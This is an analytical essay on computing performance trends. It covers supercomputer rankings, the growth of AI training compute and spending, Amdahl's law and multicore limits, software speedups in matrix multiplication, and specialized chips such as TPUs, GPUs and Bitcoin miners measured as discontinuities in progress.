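In November 2026 the 500 systems had a combined speed of 19.57 exaflops, 16 times the total in June 2018. The total grew by 39 percent a year over that period, close to the rate Strohmaier found after 2013, while the speed of the smallest system grew by only 18 percent a year. Progress from list to list is uneven. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put the total at 18.74 exaflops in June, up from 14.99 six months earlier, and LineShine's speed alone equaled more than half of that increase. Over the next six months the total rose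 by just 4.4 percent.

Only 27 systems on the November list were new, the lowest number ever by a wide margin, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the shortage of new systems to AI data centers, which were absorbing the new hardware. The list's organizers likewise concluded that growth had moved to what the industry calls AI factories. A company that owns a large AI cluster has little reason to stop paid work and run Linpack on it, so the low count does not mean that the world was buying fewer fast chips.

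The supercomputer list is now a poor gauge of the largest machines, though it was a reasonable one for most of its history. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023.

### Training runs grew much faster than chips improved

The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown faster still. It grew roughly in step with Moore's law until about 2010, then much faster. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimated that it had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. The early runs were small, and researchers could scale them up quickly by using more GPUs. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or about 10,000 in all.

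Four things determine the size of a run:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI names more chips, longer runs and better chips as the sources of growth. Its figures for Nvidia's hardware allow a rough split. From the P100 to the GB300, performance per chip rose 200-fold in nine years, a factor of 1.8 a year. If the share of peak speed that developers achieve has stayed about the same, chips multiplied by running time must account for the rest:

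5 / 1.8 = 2.8 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, better chips accounted for a little over a third of the growth, and the rest came from more chips and longer runs. Longer runs can't have accounted for most of that remainder. If runs lengthened from one month to three over six years, they would contribute a factor of 1.2 a year, leaving a factor of 2.3 a year for the number of chips. A developer that lets a run continue for years also ends up using outdated chips.

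Dividing the growth between higher spending and cheaper computation gives a more lopsided split, because better chips also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. The computation that a training dollar buys has therefore grown by about 43 percent a year (5 / 3.5 = 1.43), fairly close to the 49 percent that Epoch AI found for chips since 2023. Of the 10,000-fold increase since 2020, higher spending accounts for a factor of about 1,300 and cheaper computation for a factor of about 8.

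Both splits are approximate. The chip comparison starts four years before the training series, and its measure counts bits as well as operations. Chip prices provide a check. The price of a top Nvidia chip has risen about 21 percent a year. Buying 2.8 times as much chip time at 1.21 times the price costs 3.4 times as much, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5.

### How money replaced speed, and where that stops

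In 2003, when performance depended on a single core, a customer with ten times the usual budget could not buy a desktop processor ten times as fast, because nobody made one. By Pollack's rule, a core ten times the size would have been only about three times as fast. Work that runs in parallel does not have this limit. Thousands of chips can share the training of one neural network, so a developer who can pay for twice as many chips gets nearly twice the computation, if the connections between the chips are fast enough.

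For this kind of work, total computation grows at a rate that combines price-performance and spending:

growth in computation = growth in price-performance × growth in spending

Spending has recently grown so fast that it largely hides changes in how much computing a dollar buys. If price-performance had improved by 80 percent a year since 2020, as it did in Nordhaus's figures for the 1980s and 1990s, training runs would be about four times larger today for the same money. At the current pace, training computation grows that much in about ten months. Its steady rise is therefore weak evidence that hardware kept improving at its old pace.

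Growth in spending also runs into limits sooner than a technical trend might. If the cost of a training run starts at $100 million and grows 3.5 times a year, it reaches $4.3 billion after three years and $53 billion after five. National laboratories faced the same problem on a smaller scale when they saved up for larger supercomputers, and saving up worked for about five years.

Electricity and construction time impose further limits. The largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one that size takes about two years to build. If the trend continues, the computing used in training runs would grow 25-fold in that time, so developers have to commit to a site long before they know whether runs of that size are worth the money.

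The supply of chips grows more slowly than the largest training runs. If training computation rises fivefold each year and the computing power of newly sold chips rises 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of a year's new capacity doubles annually. Starting from 1 percent, it would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Longer runs and chips bought in earlier years can postpone that point, but eventually training computation can grow no faster than the supply and speed of chips allow.

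## How far ordinary software could use many cores

Few programs can be split across many chips as well as neural network training can. Most include steps that have to wait for earlier results, and extra cores don't speed up those steps. How much a program gained from multicore chips therefore depended on how much of its work had to run in sequence, and on how much effort programmers put into reducing that share.

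### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely sequential work limits a parallel machine. The usual form of Amdahl's law is:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of the work that must run in sequence, and n is the number of cores. If a job takes one hour on one core, the sequential part still takes s hours on n cores, while the rest takes (1 − s)/n hours. The formula gives these speedups:

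| Sequential share | 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 7.5 | 39 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |

A program with 1 percent sequential work speeds up only slightly more on two cores than a program with 10 percent, but more than four times as much on 64 cores. Good results on the first dual-core chips were therefore a poor guide to how software would run on dozens of cores.

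In SPEC's 2026 floating-point speed tests, going from 32 cores to 384 only about doubled the speed, which by Amdahl's law implies that about 2.7 percent of the work is sequential. The true share is probably smaller, because competition for memory between cores also limits the speedup.

As Ghose explains, the law ignores the time threads spend coordinating. Threads that share a counter, for example, must take turns updating it, and the more threads there are, the longer they wait. In an example Ghose constructed, a program with 1 percent sequential work on a 32-core machine runs fastest with 24 threads and slows down when more are added.

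Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. A weather service that gets 64 times as many cores may prefer a more detailed forecast to a quicker one. If the parallel part of the job grows with the number of cores and the sequential part doesn't, the right formula is Gustafson's law:

speedup = s + (1 − s) × n

With 10 percent sequential work and 64 cores, the speedup is 57.7 if the problem grows with the number of cores and 8.8 if its size stays fixed. People who want bigger or more detailed results can therefore use many more cores than people who want the same result sooner.

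The National Research Council committee drew a lesson from the 1970s, when several companies built machines that could apply one operation to a whole row of numbers. Control Data and Texas Instruments concentrated on that ability and neglected the rest of the machine. The winning design, Seymour Cray's Cray-1, was excellent at these operations and was also the fastest computer in the world at ordinary sequential work.

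### The end of automatic speedups

Few programmers had needed to think about any of this. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004), an essay for programmers, explained why they soon would. Higher clock speeds, more work per cycle and larger caches (fast memory on the chip) had helped software of every kind. Sutter expected the gains over the next few years to come from extra cores, running two threads on one core, and still larger caches. Of these, only the caches would help a program with a single thread. The vast majority of programs had just one, so each could use at most a hundredth of a 100-core chip.

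Rewriting a program for several threads is difficult because the threads can interfere with each other. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter set to 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race. It depends on exact timing, so it can go unnoticed in testing for years, especially on a machine with one processor, where threads only take turns. Sutter had met many teams whose software ran perfectly at customer sites until a customer installed a machine with several processors.

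The standard remedy is a lock, which makes other threads wait while one uses the shared data. Each lock adds to the share of the program that must run sequentially, so a program can be free of races and still run no faster than it did on one core. Compilers that automatically convert sequential code into parallel code could help a little, but Sutter warned against expecting much from them.

The difficulty of using extra cores varied a lot with the kind of software. One of Sutter's programs copied databases between servers, and he gave each copying session its own thread because the sessions hardly ever touched the same data. Many server programs handle separate requests this way, so they could use extra cores without being redesigned. A desktop program that does one thing for one user has no independent work readily available to spread across cores.

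Sutter was too pessimistic about single-threaded programs, which he expected to get little faster except from bigger caches. Benchmark scores for one program at a time rose by about 17 to 21 percent a year over the following decade. Old software still got faster without being changed, though by much less than before.

*The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a 2006 report by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar view from the hardware side. The industry planned to keep existing programming methods and double the number of cores each generation. The group thought this might work for two to eight processors but expected diminishing returns at 16 and 32. It recommended aiming for thousands of simple cores per chip, along with programming methods that work for any number of cores. The report described the move to parallel chips as "actually a retreat from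 even greater challenges", according to slides from a USENIX conference.

According to Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory whose staff worked with the group, chipmakers had switched to multicore chips without any strategy for writing parallel software. Scientists who used supercomputers had needed nearly a decade to re-engineer their programs for an earlier generation of parallel machines, and desktop programmers had even less experience. In HPCwire's *Confronting Parallelism* interview, David Patterson, a member of the group, compared multicore chips to a desperate long pass in American football, thrown before anyone had started running.

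*The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* put single-processor performance in 2006 at a third of what the old trend would have produced, and suggested that the next doubling might take five years. Doubling in five years means growth of 15 percent a year, which is close to the 17 percent in the benchmark record for 2005 to 2015.

### How many cores a program can use

Sutter's remark that most programs had one thread was an experienced programmer's judgment. Measurements exist for benchmark programs, though these are only a rough guide to what people run on their desktops. Of these benchmarks, SPEC's integer speed programs gained almost nothing from extra cores.

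Programs that seem ideal for many cores can also speed up less than expected. The work of multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, divides almost perfectly among cores because each entry in the result can be calculated separately. When Thoma tried this on a laptop for a personal blog, four threads made the program 2.47 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a program would get that speedup if 21 percent of its work were sequential. The calculation itself has hardly any sequential steps, so the cause is probably overhead.

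Researchers who study parallel chips often use PARSEC, a set of programs chosen because they run well in parallel. The share of a program's work that can run in parallel ranges from 75 percent to 99.99 percent across the set. On 64 cores, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 3.8 for the lowest share and almost 64 for the highest, so an average over such programs depends heavily on which ones are included.

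### The dark silicon projection

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, used twelve PARSEC programs to estimate how much performance the industry could gain by adding cores for five more generations, from 45 to 8 nanometers. They combined models of transistors, single cores and whole chips.

The transistor model came in two versions. The optimistic one used the ITRS roadmap of 2010, and the conservative one used less hopeful predictions by the engineer Shekhar Borkar. Over the five generations they imply:

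| | Optimistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.85 times | 1.34 times |
| Supply voltage | 0.62 times | 0.84 times |
| Power of a given core | 0.12 times | 0.22 times |

To model single cores, the researchers collected data on 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nanometers. They fitted curves for the least power and the smallest area a core needed at each level of single-thread performance. According to these curves, a core with a SPEC score of 35 needs 5.6 times the power and 2.9 times the area of one that scores 10. The researchers then used the transistor model to extend the curves to later generations.

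The chip model fits as many cores as possible within fixed limits:

number of cores = the smaller of (area budget / area per core) and (power budget / power per core)

The budgets were 111 square millimeters and 125 watts, matching the best four-core processor of 2008 without its larger caches. The researchers calculated each program's speedup over that processor with an extended form of Amdahl's law that also accounts for waiting on memory. They tried 800 designs, combining 100 kinds of core, two kinds of chip (ordinary and GPU-style), and four arrangements of cores. In one arrangement, a large core runs the sequential parts of a program and many small cores run the rest. They kept the fastest design for each program.

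Power often ran out before area did, and part of the chip then had to stay switched off as dark silicon. Suppose a designer keeps the same core for five generations under the conservative assumptions. The chip has room for 32 times as many cores, because the area per transistor has halved five times. But each core still needs 22 percent of its old power, so the power budget supports only 1/0.22, or 4.5 times as many, and 86 percent of the space for cores stays dark. Each core runs 1.34 times as fast, which makes the most work the chip can do:

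4.5 × 1.34 = 6.1 times the original

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues let their model switch to better-suited cores, which leaves less of the chip dark. Even so, under the optimistic assumptions, 21 percent of the chip was dark at 22 nanometers and more than half at 8 nanometers.

The average speedup over the five generations was 7.9 times under the optimistic assumptions and 3.7 times under the conservative ones. Doubling performance every generation would have given a speedup of 32 times. The paper reports a gap of nearly 24-fold for the optimistic case, but 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, not their ratio. A speedup of 32 times is about 4 times the optimistic figure and almost 9 times the conservative one.

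*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) spreads both results over ten years from 2008, which gives annual growth of 23 and 14 percent. The original paper followed the roadmap and dated the optimistic 8-nanometer chips to 2024. On that schedule, a 7.9-fold gain from 2010 is only 16 percent a year.

To separate the effects of power and software, the researchers varied one at a time. When they set the parallel share to 99 percent for every program and kept the power budget unchanged, most programs reached a speedup of about 15 under the optimistic assumptions. When they kept the real shares and raised the budget to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still reached a speedup of no more than 10. A lack of parallel work was therefore the main obstacle if transistors improved as the roadmap projected. Under the conservative assumptions, power was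 also a tight limit, since even a 99 percent parallel share gave a speedup of at most 6.3.

Under optimistic assumptions, the ideal chip had 442 cores, but 35 were enough for 90 percent of its speedup. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore asked whether the multicore era would be a "multicore decade", from 2004 to 2014.

### The projection against the record

A direct test would run the PARSEC programs on later chips of the same size and power. SPEC scores offer an indirect one. Applying the growth rates that Coyle and Hampton estimated, performance changed by these factors from 2008:

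| | By 2018 | By 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Integer speed (one program) | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Floating-point speed (one program, sometimes with many threads) | 7.1 | 10 |
| Integer rate (many programs at once) | 20 | 35 |
| Floating-point rate (many programs at once) | 17 | 28 |

Scores for single programs rose by close to the projected 3.7 and 7.9, but partly for reasons the model excluded. Throughput, measured by the rate scores, rose far more than either projection. This doesn't refute the model, because the rate tests run independent copies of a program, which have no sequential share, and the tested servers changed in size over the period. But the projection is a poor estimate of what data centers gained.

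The conservative assumption about clock speed proved fairly accurate. The starting processor ran at 3.2 gigahertz, so the conservative factor implies 4.3 gigahertz after five generations and the optimistic factor implies 12.3. Clock speeds were still about 4 gigahertz in 2020. The roadmap's forecasts were again too high, even after the cuts made in 2007.

The model assumed that new cores would benefit from better transistors but not from better designs than those of 2008. This assumption did not hold. On the model's conservative path, a core of a given design gained only 34 percent in single-thread performance over the decade, while actual integer speed scores nearly quadrupled. Compilers and faster memory account for some of the increase, but designers also found ways to do more work per cycle.

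Manufacturers also stopped holding chip size and power constant. Server chips have grown, and many now draw several hundred watts. The model excluded such chips by design, because it was meant to estimate what a chip of constant size and power could do. A customer with a well-cooled data center may accept a hotter chip if it replaces several others.

The multicore era continued past 2014, at least for servers. AMD now sells chips with 192 cores, more than five times the 35 at which the performance of the PARSEC programs had nearly stopped improving. Buyers mostly use these chips to run separate tasks. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not study server workloads directly, but they expected competition for memory and storage to limit those too.

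Dark silicon became a normal part of chip design. Processors slow their clocks and turn off idle cores to avoid overheating, and designers use some of the spare area for accelerators that run only part of the time.

### What programmers had left unused

Software can waste computing power by running inefficiently as well as by leaving cores idle. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the computer scientist Charles Leiserson said that until about 2004 there was little point in working hard to make software fast. A programmer who spent two years doubling a program's speed would have gained little over one who waited for the next processors.

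*There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (*Science*, 2020), showed how much speed this can leave unused. Its example is multiplying two large matrices, which takes four lines of Python. According to Mytton's summary of the article, *Paper notes*, rewriting the program in C made it 47 times as fast, and further work brought the total speedup to 62,806 times.

Schardl (2023), another of the article's authors, gives a version from an MIT course with slightly different steps. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and every version of the program runs on the same machine:

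| Change | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Rewrite in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Rewrite in C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Reorder the loops | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Turn on compiler optimization | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Split the loops among cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Divide the work into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Let the compiler use vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
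| Choose vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is slow here because it interprets each operation while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops keeps the arithmetic the same but makes the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory, so the processor finds more of them in its cache. Small blocks also help, because a core can finish with the data in its cache before fetching more. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

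The first five versions of the program used only one core. Splitting the loops among cores then gave the largest single gain, a factor of 18. The other steps together gave a factor of almost 3,000, so the largest loss in this program came from how programmers had used each core.

The total speedup looks especially large because the original Python program reached only about 0.001 percent of the machine's peak speed. The final version reached about 42 percent, so at most another factor of 2.4 remained. In course slides by FastCode, Intel's ready-made mathematics library finishes in 0.41 seconds, almost as fast as the best hand-tuned version. A programmer who called that library from the start would have had nearly the whole gain without the intermediate work.

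PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), by developers of a faster version of Python, shows the same problem. In its test, a C program ran 237 times as fast as plain Python, compared with 47 times in the *Science* article. NumPy, a free library widely used with Python, ran 2,992 times as fast as plain Python. The developers warned that the task is completely unsuited to plain Python and so gives "very exaggerated results". Someone who already uses NumPy has far less to gain from a rewrite than the headline figure suggests.

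In Thoma's small test of matrix multiplication, moving the same Python program to a newer laptop made it about 2.6 times as fast, while switching to a tuned library made it 94 times as fast. Matrix multiplication is an unusually favorable case because it is simple, regular and so common that experts have spent decades tuning it. Most software performs many different operations, and no single loop takes nearly all the running time.

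### Sudden gains in one program, gradual gains in many

For a single program, a rewrite produces a jump. Single-thread performance grew by about 21 percent a year after 2004 on Preshing's estimate. At that rate, the factor of 18 from splitting the loops among cores equals:

ln(18) / ln(1.21) = 15 years of progress

By AI Impacts' standard, that is a moderate discontinuity. The factor of 385 from the steps before it is equivalent to 31 years of progress, and the whole sequence to 57 years. The hardware needed for these gains had usually been on sale for some time, so the date of the jump depends on when somebody does the work.

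Amdahl's law also explains why such jumps rarely appear in the total amount of work a company's computers do. If a program takes 5 percent of a data center's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the rest of the work still takes 95 percent:

1 / (0.95 + 0.05/100) = 1.05

The data center gains 5 percent. Many rewrites of this size, by different teams at different times, would look like steady growth.

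Rewriting a program to run faster noticeably reduces total computing time if that program accounts for much of it. Suppose a program takes half of a company's computing time, and a rewrite makes it 50 times as fast. The whole workload then takes 51 percent of its original time, so the company nearly doubles its capacity. If the company then speeds up a program that originally took 10 percent of the time by the same factor, the workload takes 41 percent of its original time. Capacity rises by only about a quarter more, though the second rewrite may cost as much as the first.

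This pattern fits what Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues expected. They wrote that gains from software, algorithms and hardware design would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, the university's announcement of the article, says that speedups may be dramatic at first, but that later improvements may be smaller and take a lot of effort. Organizations may also have to pay for a lot of engineering before they learn whether it was worthwhile.

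Shared libraries can spread a speedup more widely. If developers make a popular library twice as fast, every program that relies on it speeds up as soon as its users install the update, without being rewritten. Each program's gain depends on how much of its time it spends in the library.

The incentive to do this work depends mostly on how many machines run the program, because a rewrite costs about the same for one machine as for a million. Neil Thompson told MIT CSAIL that for companies such as Google and Amazon, even small improvements in software can be worth a lot of money. If a rewrite costs $500,000 and makes a program 10 percent cheaper to run, it pays for itself within a year only if the program costs at least $5 million a year to run. Most programs cost far less than that, so their owners have good reason not to rewrite them.

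## Specialized chips measured against general processors

When one kind of work takes up enough computers, their owner can design a chip for it as well as rewrite the program. Google had considered special hardware since 2006 but saw no need for it, because the few programs that could use it ran on spare machines at almost no extra cost. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing their speech with neural networks would require twice as many data centers. It then designed, built and installed the first tensor processing unit (TPU) in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and compares it with the processors and GPUs of its time.

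### Why accelerators gain

Because neural networks mostly multiply numbers and add up the results, the TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 simple units, each of which does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 megahertz, the most the grid can do is:

65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million cycles per second = 92 trillion operations per second

Google's standard server processor at the time, an 18-core Intel chip, ran at more than three times the clock speed but peaked at 2.6 trillion operations a second on the same kind of numbers.

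So many units fit on the TPU partly because its control circuits take up only 2 percent of the chip. A general processor has to run any program, so it has circuits that predict the next instructions, reorder them, and keep recently used data close by. A neural network goes through the same known steps every time, so the TPU's designers left those circuits out.

The units are also small because they work on 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for running a trained network. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. For addition, the reduction is 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area.

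Planning how data moves also saves energy by reducing reads from large memories, which take far more energy than arithmetic. The TPU loads part of the network's weights (the numbers set during training) into the grid ahead of time. Each input value then enters at one side and passes from unit to unit, so one read from memory serves 256 multiplications.

Only certain kinds of work get these savings. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) lists four properties that make a calculation suitable for a specialized chip: much of it can run in parallel, its steps are stable and regular, it needs few memory accesses for each operation, and it tolerates less precise numbers. Neural networks have all four. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that people had wanted a database chip for decades, but that database calculations are poorly suited to one.

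### One graphics chip, two verdicts

Some of the first evidence that neural networks suit GPUs came from Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained deep belief networks, a type of neural network popular at the time, on small patches of photographs. They compared an Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 simple cores, with a 3.16-gigahertz dual-core processor that ran a highly tuned mathematics library. These are the times for one million training examples:

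| Network size (inputs × hidden units) | Processor (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

The GPU cut the time for the largest network from 35 hours to 29 minutes. It was only about 10 times faster for networks that used many small matrices, and 5 to 15 times faster for sparse coding, another learning method.

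The timings reported by Raina and colleagues suggest that the higher speedups came more from the processor slowing down on large networks than from the GPU speeding up. Raina and colleagues attributed them to large matrices, which give a GPU more work to do in parallel. The largest network has 10.75 times as many connections as the 1,024 × 4,096 network. The GPU took 9.4 times as long to train it, while the processor took 42 times as long. If the processor's training time had grown in proportion to the number of connections, the speedup would have been about 19 instead of 73.

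A year later, researchers at Intel argued that weak baselines were common. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, ran 14 short parallel programs on the same model of GPU and on a four-core Intel Core i7-960. They tuned the code for both chips or used the best available versions. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average, far below the speedups in earlier studies:

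| Task | Earlier speedup | Speedup with tuned code |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a fluid | 114 | 5.0 |
| Pricing stock options | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Counting pixels by brightness | 40 | 1.8 |

Many of the earlier studies had compared tuned GPU code with untuned processor code, and some had used laptop processors. The hardware also makes a 100-fold gain implausible for some of these tasks. The fluid simulation, for example, is limited by how fast a chip can fetch data, and the GPU could fetch 141 gigabytes a second, 4.4 times as much as the processor's 32.

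Results varied a lot by task. The GPU was almost 15 times as fast as the general processor at detecting collisions between objects, because it could use circuits designed for graphics. The general processor was faster at sorting and at one step of a physics simulation.

Intel sold processors, so it had an interest in this result. The blogger mrb objected that the study compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent processor. The objection is fair, but a GPU twice as fast would have raised the average speedup only to 5. The study did favor the GPU in one way, by leaving out the time to copy data to and from the card. Raina and colleagues had found that copying took 99.5 percent of the time when they multiplied a single pair of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. They avoided most of this copying by keeping the network on the card throughout training.

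On matrix multiplication, the main work in training a deep belief network, Lee and colleagues measured a GPU advantage of 3.9 times over four cores, which would be about 8 times over two such cores. The 2009 test used an older, slower processor, but its speedup of 73 times is still probably due more to the processor's poor performance on large networks than to the GPU.

### Google's test of the TPU

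Jouppi and colleagues used a more realistic workload of six neural networks from Google's products, which represented 95 percent of the company's demand for running trained networks. They compared one TPU with one 18-core Intel processor and with one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 card. All three were in Google's data centers in 2015.

The TPU was between 1.2 and 71 times as fast as the processor, depending on the network. The geometric mean of these speedups was 14.5, and the average weighted by how much Google used each network was 29.2. By the same two averages, the K80 chip was 1.1 and 1.9 times as fast as the processor.

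Part of the TPU's lead came from a limit on response time. Chips run neural networks most efficiently when they handle many requests in one batch, but larger batches make users wait longer. One application had to answer 99 percent of requests within 7 milliseconds. At about that limit, the general processor reached 42 percent of its maximum throughput, the K80 37 percent, and the TPU 80 percent. The gap would have been smaller for offline work without a deadline.

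This comparison also depends on the baseline, because the processor ran floating-point code while the TPU used 8-bit numbers. When Google's engineers rewrote one network to use 8-bit numbers on the processor, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt, not counting the host server's power, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, and its weighted speed advantage would have fallen from 29 times to about 8.

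The first TPU was far from the best chip Google could have built. It averaged less than a quarter of its peak speed, mostly because it was waiting for weights from memory. Its engineers estimated that it would have been two to three times as fast with the K80's type of memory.

### The gains in years of progress

The chips in each test were roughly contemporary, so the speedup can serve directly as the jump factor in AI Impacts' formula. With earlier progress of 50 percent a year, a 30-fold gain equals:

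ln(30) / ln(1.5) = 8.4 years

The result depends on both the gain and the earlier growth rate:

| Comparison | Gain | Years at 50% a year | Years at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, average of 14 tuned programs | 2.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| GPU, smallest deep belief network | 12.9 | 6.3 | 14.0 |
| GPU, largest deep belief network | 72.6 | 10.6 | 23.5 |
| TPU, if the processor had also used 8-bit code | 8.3 | 5.2 | 11.6 |
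| TPU, as measured and weighted by use | about 30 | 8.4 | 18.7 |

If general processors improve by 50 percent a year, only the speedup for the largest deep belief network passes ten years of progress, AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, and the baseline for that speedup is doubtful. If they improve by 20 percent a year, every speedup passes the threshold except the average for the 14 tuned programs.

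The higher rate is the better choice for neural networks because they can use many cores. Single programs sped up by 20 percent a year after 2004, but processor throughput grew by about 42 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. At the higher rate, the TPU was 9.7 years ahead as measured, or 6 years with the 8-bit correction. Both figures fall short of AI Impacts' standard, the first only narrowly, though the TPU was a large and sudden gain for Google.

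These results are dated. The networks had at most about 100 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards, and GPUs have since gained their own units for multiplying matrices. Google's lead over Nvidia appears to have narrowed as a result. In 2015 the TPU was 13 to 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 chip. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e offered about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because of how the chips were priced. The 2015 figure compares speed per chip, not per dollar, so the two aren't directly comparable.

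New generations of AI chips have brought ordinary speedups on real work. *Defying Moore*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, compares Nvidia's V100 of 2017 with its A100 of 2020 on six standard AI tasks. The A100 was 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. Growth of 50 percent a year would have made it 3.4 times as fast over those three years.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining suits specialized chips even better than neural networks do. Miners apply one fixed function, SHA-256, to a huge number of inputs until an output meets a target, and whoever succeeds first earns a payment. The attempts are independent, and electricity is a major cost. After Bitcoin started in 2009, miners moved from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure. Custom chips overtook these by about 2013.

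Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, compared mining chips by how many attempts they made per second for each square millimeter of chip. The best custom chip did about 600,000 times as well as an AMD Athlon 64 processor and about 600 times as well as the first custom chips. Of that factor of 600, better transistors accounted for about 300 and better design for only about 2. The whole gain therefore breaks down like this:

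600,000 = 1,000 (from processor to first custom chip) × 300 (transistors) × 2 (later design)

The factor of 1,000 covers the moves to GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips together. It is a clear discontinuity, equal to 17 years of progress at 50 percent a year.

Energy efficiency followed a similar course. Custom chips did several orders of magnitude more work per joule than general processors, but later gains came from better transistors. Excluding the effect of transistors, efficiency fell when miners moved from 110-nanometer to 28-nanometer chips, then improved again. Manufacturers made that move in 15 months, too quickly for chip design to keep up.

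The 300-fold gain from transistors was fast because mining chips were catching up with ordinary processors. The first custom miners used 130-nanometer technology, which had been on sale since about 2001, and within about four years their successors used 16-nanometer technology. Ordinary processors had taken well over a decade to make the same transition. Nearly everything needed for the gain already existed, and the gain came when mining became profitable enough to pay for custom chips.

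### Did GPUs themselves improve gradually?

A program can suddenly run much faster when it moves to a GPU, even if GPUs themselves improve smoothly. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) covers 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. It found that the number of calculations a GPU can do per second for each watt doubled every three to four years, or grew 19 to 26 percent a year. A new GPU would need about 6 to 10 times the expected efficiency to count as a moderate discontinuity against that trend, and the study describes no leap of that size.

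GPU performance rose faster than efficiency because the chips also became larger and used more power. The top models reached about 300 watts between 2010 and 2012, up from about 150, and cooling then limited further increases. Clock speeds tripled from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz, which Sun and colleagues consider the most important source of GPU progress. GPU clock speeds could keep rising after 2004 because they had started well below the speeds at which general processors stalled. The largest single increase came around 2016, when one product line went from 1,216 to 1,733 megahertz, a gain of 43 percent.

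Processors also closed part of the gap by adding cores and vector instructions. By 2019, one Intel server chip had more than half the peak speed of Nvidia's V100, though most processors were still about ten times slower than GPUs.

These are theoretical peak speeds for 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, so they leave out the low-precision circuits that matter most for AI. The trend is good evidence that GPUs improved gradually as general parallel processors, but weaker evidence about their progress on neural networks.

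GPUs improved gradually, but their new users saw sudden gains because GPUs were already well ahead of general processors on suitable work when Nvidia released its CUDA tools. Each program gained the benefit of that accumulated lead when somebody adapted it to run on GPUs.

### A fast lane and a slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth argue that these switches divide computer users into a fast lane, for those who can move to specialized chips, and a slow lane for everyone else. For decades, almost everyone bought the same general processors. Sales paid for research and new factories, which produced better processors and attracted more buyers. As progress slows, users with suitable work leave for specialized chips, so the market for general processors grows more slowly and further improvements become harder to finance.

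A specialized chip has to stay ahead of general processors long enough to repay its design cost. If general processors improve by 48 percent a year, they overtake a chip with a twofold lead in less than two years. At 8 percent a year, they need nine. Thompson and Spanuth built this into a model and calculated how many chips a buyer would need before a custom design made sense:

| Speedup from the specialized chip | Chips needed when processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve 8% a year |
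|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
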